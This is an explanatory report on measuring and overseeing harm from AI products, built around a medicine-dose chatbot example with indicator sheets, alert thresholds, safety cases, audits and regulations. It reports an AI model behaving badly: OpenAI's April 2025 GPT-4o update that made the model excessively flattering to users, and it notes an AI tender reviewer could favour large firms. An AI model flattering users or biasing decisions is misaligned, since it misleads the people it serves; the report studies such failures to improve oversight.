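More data would solve that problem, but an alert level based on history would still detect only changes, even if the usual level were unacceptable. If a chatbot had always got 2% of doses wrong, a weekly sample of 2,000 would not reach the second alert level until the rate was above 2.6%. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit based on its risk tolerance. Alert levels work best for technical systems with plenty of data, such as aircraft engines. They are less dependable where people's behaviour affects the numbers, such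 as when users change what they ask a chatbot.

Aviation has also had trouble with fixed limits. International rules used to require each country to establish an "acceptable level of safety performance". ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) refers to the challenges countries faced in doing this. Amended rules, applicable from 26 November 2026, replace that provision with more basic requirements for managing safety performance. Aviation regulators have decades of accident data, so a single overall limit is unlikely to be easier for AI developers to set.

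### An indicator sheet for the dose chatbot

An organisation can write down everything that the loop needs on one page. The sheet below completes the dose-chatbot example.

| Entry | Wrong-dose rate |
|---|---|
| Definition | Share of dose answers that exceed the official maximum by more than 10% |
| Denominator | Dose answers shown to users that week |
| Data source | Two pharmacists read a random sample of 2,000 |
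| Known error | Six errors in the sample give a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 0.65%; the rate leaves out doses that are too low and correct adult doses that parents give to children |
| Owner | Head of medical content |
| Threshold | Inner: above 0.5% (11 or more errors). Outer: above 1% (21 or more) |
| Action | Inner: find the cause within two days. Outer: stop stating doses for the affected medicines at once |
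| Time to detect | From the release of a fault to the alarm; goal: seven days |
| Time to fix | From the alarm to a corrected version; goal: three days |
| Review date | Every six months, and before each new model |

Organisations are most likely to leave out the "known error" entry, and it can change how people read the other entries. A manager who knows that the rate excludes low doses will not take 0.3% as proof that the answers are right. The review date matters because an indicator can stop being useful. If the pharmacists found no errors for a year, the developer might need a harder question or a larger sample.

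### How often chance raises the alarm

If the true rate stays at 0.3%, the sample will still contain 11 or more errors in about 4% of weeks. That averages 2.2 false alarms a year, with about a 90% chance of at least one. The next table applies ICAO's three alert levels to the same chatbot. The standard deviation is about 2.4 errors, so the developer's inner threshold happens to match the second level.

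| Alert level | Errors that trigger it | False alarms per year | Chance per week of noticing that the rate has doubled to 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average + 1 standard deviation | 9 or more | 8 | 85% |
| Average + 2 standard deviations | 11 or more | 2.2 | 65% |
| Average + 3 standard deviations | 14 or more | 0.2 | 32% |

The best row depends on the purpose. With the first, the team would investigate a false alarm every six or seven weeks, and with the last, it would usually miss a doubling in any given week. The number of false alarms also depends heavily on how close the true rate is to the limit. At 0.4%, which is still acceptable, the inner threshold would produce nearly ten false alarms a year.

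Each additional indicator adds false alarms. With 20 independent indicators, each as sensitive as the inner threshold, at least one would raise a false alarm in 58% of weeks.

To reduce false alarms, the pharmacists could read a second sample of 2,000 answers immediately after an alarm, and the team would investigate only if these also contained 11 or more errors. False alarms would fall to about one in ten years, but the average time to notice a doubling would rise from about 1.5 weeks to 2.3. The developer should skip the second sample for the outer threshold, because 21 errors would almost never occur by chance at a true rate of 0.3%, and waiting could leave people with dangerous answers.

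### Time to detect and time to fix

How much harm a fault does depends partly on how long it lasts:

extra wrong answers = extra error rate × conversations per day × (days to detect + days to fix)

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day about doses, and a faulty update raises its error rate by one percentage point. If the developer takes seven days to notice the fault and three to fix it, users will see 1,000 extra wrong answers. Under the earlier assumptions that 5% of users take the wrong dose and 10% of those fall ill, five people will fall ill. If the developer noticed within one day and still took three to fix the fault, the number would fall to two without any improvement in the model.

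Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend tracking the average time to detect failures and recover from them, and the share of seriously wrong outputs that staff correct before anyone acts on them. This is a perspective paper with no new data, and these metrics have not been shown to reduce harm.

An average detection time includes only detected faults, so a developer could report an average of two days while an undetected fault from last spring was still giving people wrong doses. The average also depends on when counting starts. Counting from the day of discovery would leave out the long delay before OpenAI found some of its agents' June incidents.

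Planted errors give some idea of what reviewers miss. If a colleague adds 20 wrong answers to the pharmacists' weekly sample and they catch 18, their measured recall is 90%, but their true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If the test is repeated every week for three months and they still catch 90%, the range would narrow to roughly 86% to 93%. The planted errors must be as subtle as real ones, and the developer must remove them before calculating the wrong-dose rate.

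Reports of near-misses are harder to use as a target. A limit on their number would discourage staff from reporting, while a quota would encourage trivial reports. An increase may mean the product has got worse or staff are more willing to speak up, so reading the reports is more useful to a developer than setting a threshold.

### The people who have to act

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into three layers. For the chatbot, a pharmacist on duty who blocks a single answer provides real-time oversight. Engineers who see a trend over several weeks and retrain the model provide systemic oversight. A compliance officer provides the third layer by ordering a correction when the product breaks a legal or contractual duty. The wrong-dose rate arrives weekly, so it is of little use to the pharmacist, who needs a warning about the answer on the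 screen.

Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers need both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to intervene. If the head of product is the only person who can switch off dose answers, the head of medical content may recognise a problem but be unable to intervene. The owner named on the indicator sheet could then only report the problem.

Kasneci and Kasneci call such an arrangement "fictional human oversight". They recommend stating in advance which failures will stop a release or return users to the previous version, and measuring how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the system. But if reviewers approve 99% of answers unchanged, the answers may be excellent, or the reviewers may have stopped reading them. Planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them can distinguish these cases.

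### Metrics as evidence in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "no more than 0.5% of the chatbot's dose answers are wrong". The evidence might be the pharmacists' weekly results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim: the sample is random, the pharmacists recognise most errors, and the model has not changed since they read the answers. If any of these reasons is false, a low error rate no longer supports the claim.

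UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles, is built around such an argument. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* quotes Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, as saying that nobody can "pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it". Companies must instead put together their own case. Philip Koopman, who helped write the standard, says that companies need to address only the items that matter for their vehicle, and that the long list is meant to keep them from overlooking one.

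Under UL 4600, safety performance indicators test whether the claims and assumptions in the safety case still hold once the vehicle is on the road. Suppose a company claims that its cars detect pedestrians early enough to stop. It could count late detections per million miles and set a limit. If the cars exceed the limit, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hit. The company then has to find the cause, which may be in the training data, the tests or the way it operates the cars, and correct the vehicle or the safety case.

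The dose chatbot's developer could monitor the assumptions in its safety case. This would show which assumption was mistaken, whereas an aviation alert level shows only that a rate has changed. For example, if the safety case assumes that 95% of dose questions are in English, a rise in Spanish questions should prompt a review before the error rate changes.

### Agreement between reviewers in a tender evaluation

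Lee and colleagues applied their method to a government pilot that evaluates suppliers' bids for public contracts. Two people normally score each bid independently and settle any differences. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of them. It received the bid and the scoring criteria but no past decisions, because training on those could have produced artificial agreement.

No definitive list of correct scores exists, so the researchers claimed only that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. They tested both arrangements on 200 synthetic tenders. Two humans were inconsistent with each other in 3.0% of judgements, compared with 2.8% for a human and the AI. The researchers had set a limit of 5%, and concluded that the organisation could safely adopt the AI reviewer.

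The figures support only the conclusion that the two results are practically the same. If the figures are simple shares of the 200 tenders, they differ by less than half a tender, and the confidence interval for the human pair alone runs from about 1% to 6%. Averaging several scores per tender could make the figures more precise, but the difference would still be negligible.

The 5% limit also tests a different claim from the one in the safety case. Showing that the new process is no worse than the old one would require a limit on the *difference* between them, but the researchers compared the new process's own rate of 2.8% with 5%. A process with 4.9% inconsistency would pass that test despite being well above the human rate.

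Even a precise measurement of agreement would not show that the decisions were right. In the invented example below, each reviewer accepts or rejects a tender and is wrong 4% of the time.

| Per 10,000 tenders | Reviewers make unrelated mistakes | Reviewers make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by each reviewer | 400 | 400 |
| Disagreements | 768 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions on which both agree | 16 | 400 |

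The second pair looks perfectly consistent but lets through 25 times as many wrong decisions as the first. A second reviewer is there to catch what the first one missed, so a fall in disagreement can be a bad sign. GPT-4o was shown no past tenders, but it could still favor well-written bids from large firms, as people do.

The claim also covered safety and fairness, which the inconsistency rate does not measure. Synthetic tenders also cannot show what happens once suppliers learn to write for an AI reader. Stronger evidence would come from tenders with planted faults, from a panel of experts who examine cases on which both reviewers agree, and from the later performance of the winning suppliers. The case would also need new evidence whenever the model changed, and Lee and colleagues warn that the model's owner may change it without the customer's control.

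### What the rules require

Several sets of rules now require or encourage developers to monitor their systems, but none tells them which harm metric to use.

The most detailed advice on choosing metrics is voluntary. NIST's *Measure*, part of the US agency's guidance on managing AI risks, recommends that organisations start with the most significant risks, define acceptable limits, and plan what to do when a system exceeds them. It also recommends recording which metrics they considered but did not use, and which risks they will not measure and why. Recording the unmeasured risks is particularly useful because readers of a safety report otherwise can't tell whether a missing harm is rare or unexamined. NIST is revising this guidance.

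The table compares the main rules. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models. Developers of general-purpose models can use the EU code of practice to show that they comply.

| Rule | Status | What developers must do | Numbers in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's *Measure* | Voluntary; under revision | Choose metrics and limits, and justify gaps | None |
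| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Originally due in August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 | Monitor products after sale and report serious incidents | Reports within 15 days, 10 after a death, and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; published in July 2025 | Define measurable risk tiers for the most capable models and report serious incidents | Reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
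| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework with capability thresholds and report critical incidents | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Reports within 72 hours |

The AI Act comes closest to prescribing a metric. It requires providers of high-risk systems to state how accurate a system is and which metric they used, but lets them choose the metric. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no maximum probability for such an incident, so two companies could comply while accepting very different levels of risk.

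Most of the numbers in these laws are reporting deadlines, which generally run from when a company learns of an incident. A company that takes three months to notice that its chatbot has injured someone can still report on time. Regulators that want earlier detection would also need to ask how long the company took to notice each incident.

The White House has set deadlines for AI safety oversight. On 3 December 2026, officials from the Trump administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. These steps could improve the numbers that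 companies already produce, but they do not set a limit on any harm. The accord is also nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

There is a good case for letting developers choose their metrics, because a metric set by law would become a target that companies are tempted to game, and it could be outdated within a year. But free choice also lets companies pick flattering measures that nobody can compare. Regulators could avoid much of both problems by prescribing the form of a metric instead of its value. They could require companies to publish every rate with its definition, denominator, confidence interval and known errors, and to recalculate old figures when a definition changes.

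### Who checks the numbers

An audit can show that a company calculated a number correctly without showing that the number means what people think. For example, in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting*, the accounting firm Ernst & Young gave its opinion on Meta's enforcement figures for the last three months of 2021. It concluded in May 2022 that Meta's statements about its internal controls and its calculations were fair "in all material respects".

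Ernst & Young expressly gave no opinion on Meta's rules or on how it identified, labelled and removed violating posts, but Meta's estimates of how often users see such posts depend on those labels. Meta reported that hate speech made up 0.02% to 0.03% of views on Facebook. If reviewers had missed half of the hate speech in the sample, the true figure would have been about twice as high, and the auditor's opinion could have stayed the same.

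Ernst & Young also warned that different but acceptable measurement techniques can give materially different results. In 2022, at least two people reviewed every item in Meta's samples, but Meta now says that only some items get a second reviewer. Even if an auditor confirmed that Meta followed its own procedure in both periods, readers wouldn't know how much the change affected the trend.

A fuller audit of the dose chatbot would go beyond the calculation:

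| What the auditor checks | How | Did the Meta opinion cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Recompute the rate from the pharmacists' labels | Yes |
| Controls over reporting | Try to remove bad answers from the sample unnoticed | Yes |
| Labels | Have other pharmacists relabel 500 answers without seeing the first labels | No |
| Validity | Compare error rates with calls to poison centres | No |
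| Response | Trace each breach to a decision and a correction | No |

The last row concerns the organisation more than the model. Two companies can find the same fault, and one may fix it while the other puts it aside to meet a launch date. Audits of how organisations manage safety remain uncommon in AI, so outsiders usually cannot tell which of these a company would do. The auditors that the six companies have agreed to hire could change this if they can choose their own samples, see what happened after each alarm and publish conclusions that the company dislikes, but they would add much less if they checked only the calculations.

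### When harm metrics conflict with growth targets

Acting on a harm metric often worsens another metric that the company tracks. If the dose chatbot stops answering questions about fever syrup, its weekly use will fall, and the head of product may have promised investors that use would rise.

OpenAI faced a conflict of this kind in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. In an account published that May, OpenAI said that the update had done well in automated tests and that users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI called the release the wrong decision and said that it would in future let concerns about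 behaviour block a launch, even when they rested on qualitative evidence and the trial results looked good.

The Khaleej Times article about ChatGPT users who lost touch with reality reports that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In August, OpenAI had said that it measured success by whether people got what they came for, not by time spent or clicks. A target for daily users is compatible with that statement, since someone can visit every day for a few useful minutes, but it still gives staff a reason to prefer a model that people find hard to stop using.

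Facebook had a similar dispute over the algorithm that orders its news feed. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal documents about "meaningful social interactions", a score based largely on comments and reshares. Facebook's researchers had found that rewarding these interactions favoured angry and misleading posts. The company reduced one part of the reward for political and health content. According to an internal memo, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not want to extend the change if it significantly reduced the interaction score. Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the narrower criticism that the company could reject a measure to reduce harm because it lowered a growth metric.

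A developer can also end up favoring growth over safety without deciding to, because growth is much easier to measure. Suppose the dose chatbot's developer tests a new version on 100,000 users and keeps another 100,000 on the old one. The share who return the next week rises from 50% to 51%, and the true wrong-dose rate doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. Computers count returning users automatically, so the developer has enough data to show that the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. Pharmacists can read only 2,000 answers from each group, and they find 6 errors from the old version and 12 from the new one. If the two versions had the same error rate, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The developer would then truthfully report a statistically significant gain in use and no statistically significant change in errors.

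The developer can correct this imbalance by releasing the update only after showing that errors have not risen by more than a stated margin, rather than releasing it unless errors have clearly risen. For a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the pharmacists would need to read about 37,000 answers from each group. Weighted sampling could reduce that number considerably, but the test would still take far more work than counting returning users.

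The developer also has to decide who can overrule the result. If the head of product can waive the limit and earns a bonus for growth, they will probably waive it when growth is poor. A better arrangement is to give the decision to someone whose pay does not depend on how much the system is used, and to require anyone who overrules the result to record the reason and the number of extra wrong doses they expect.
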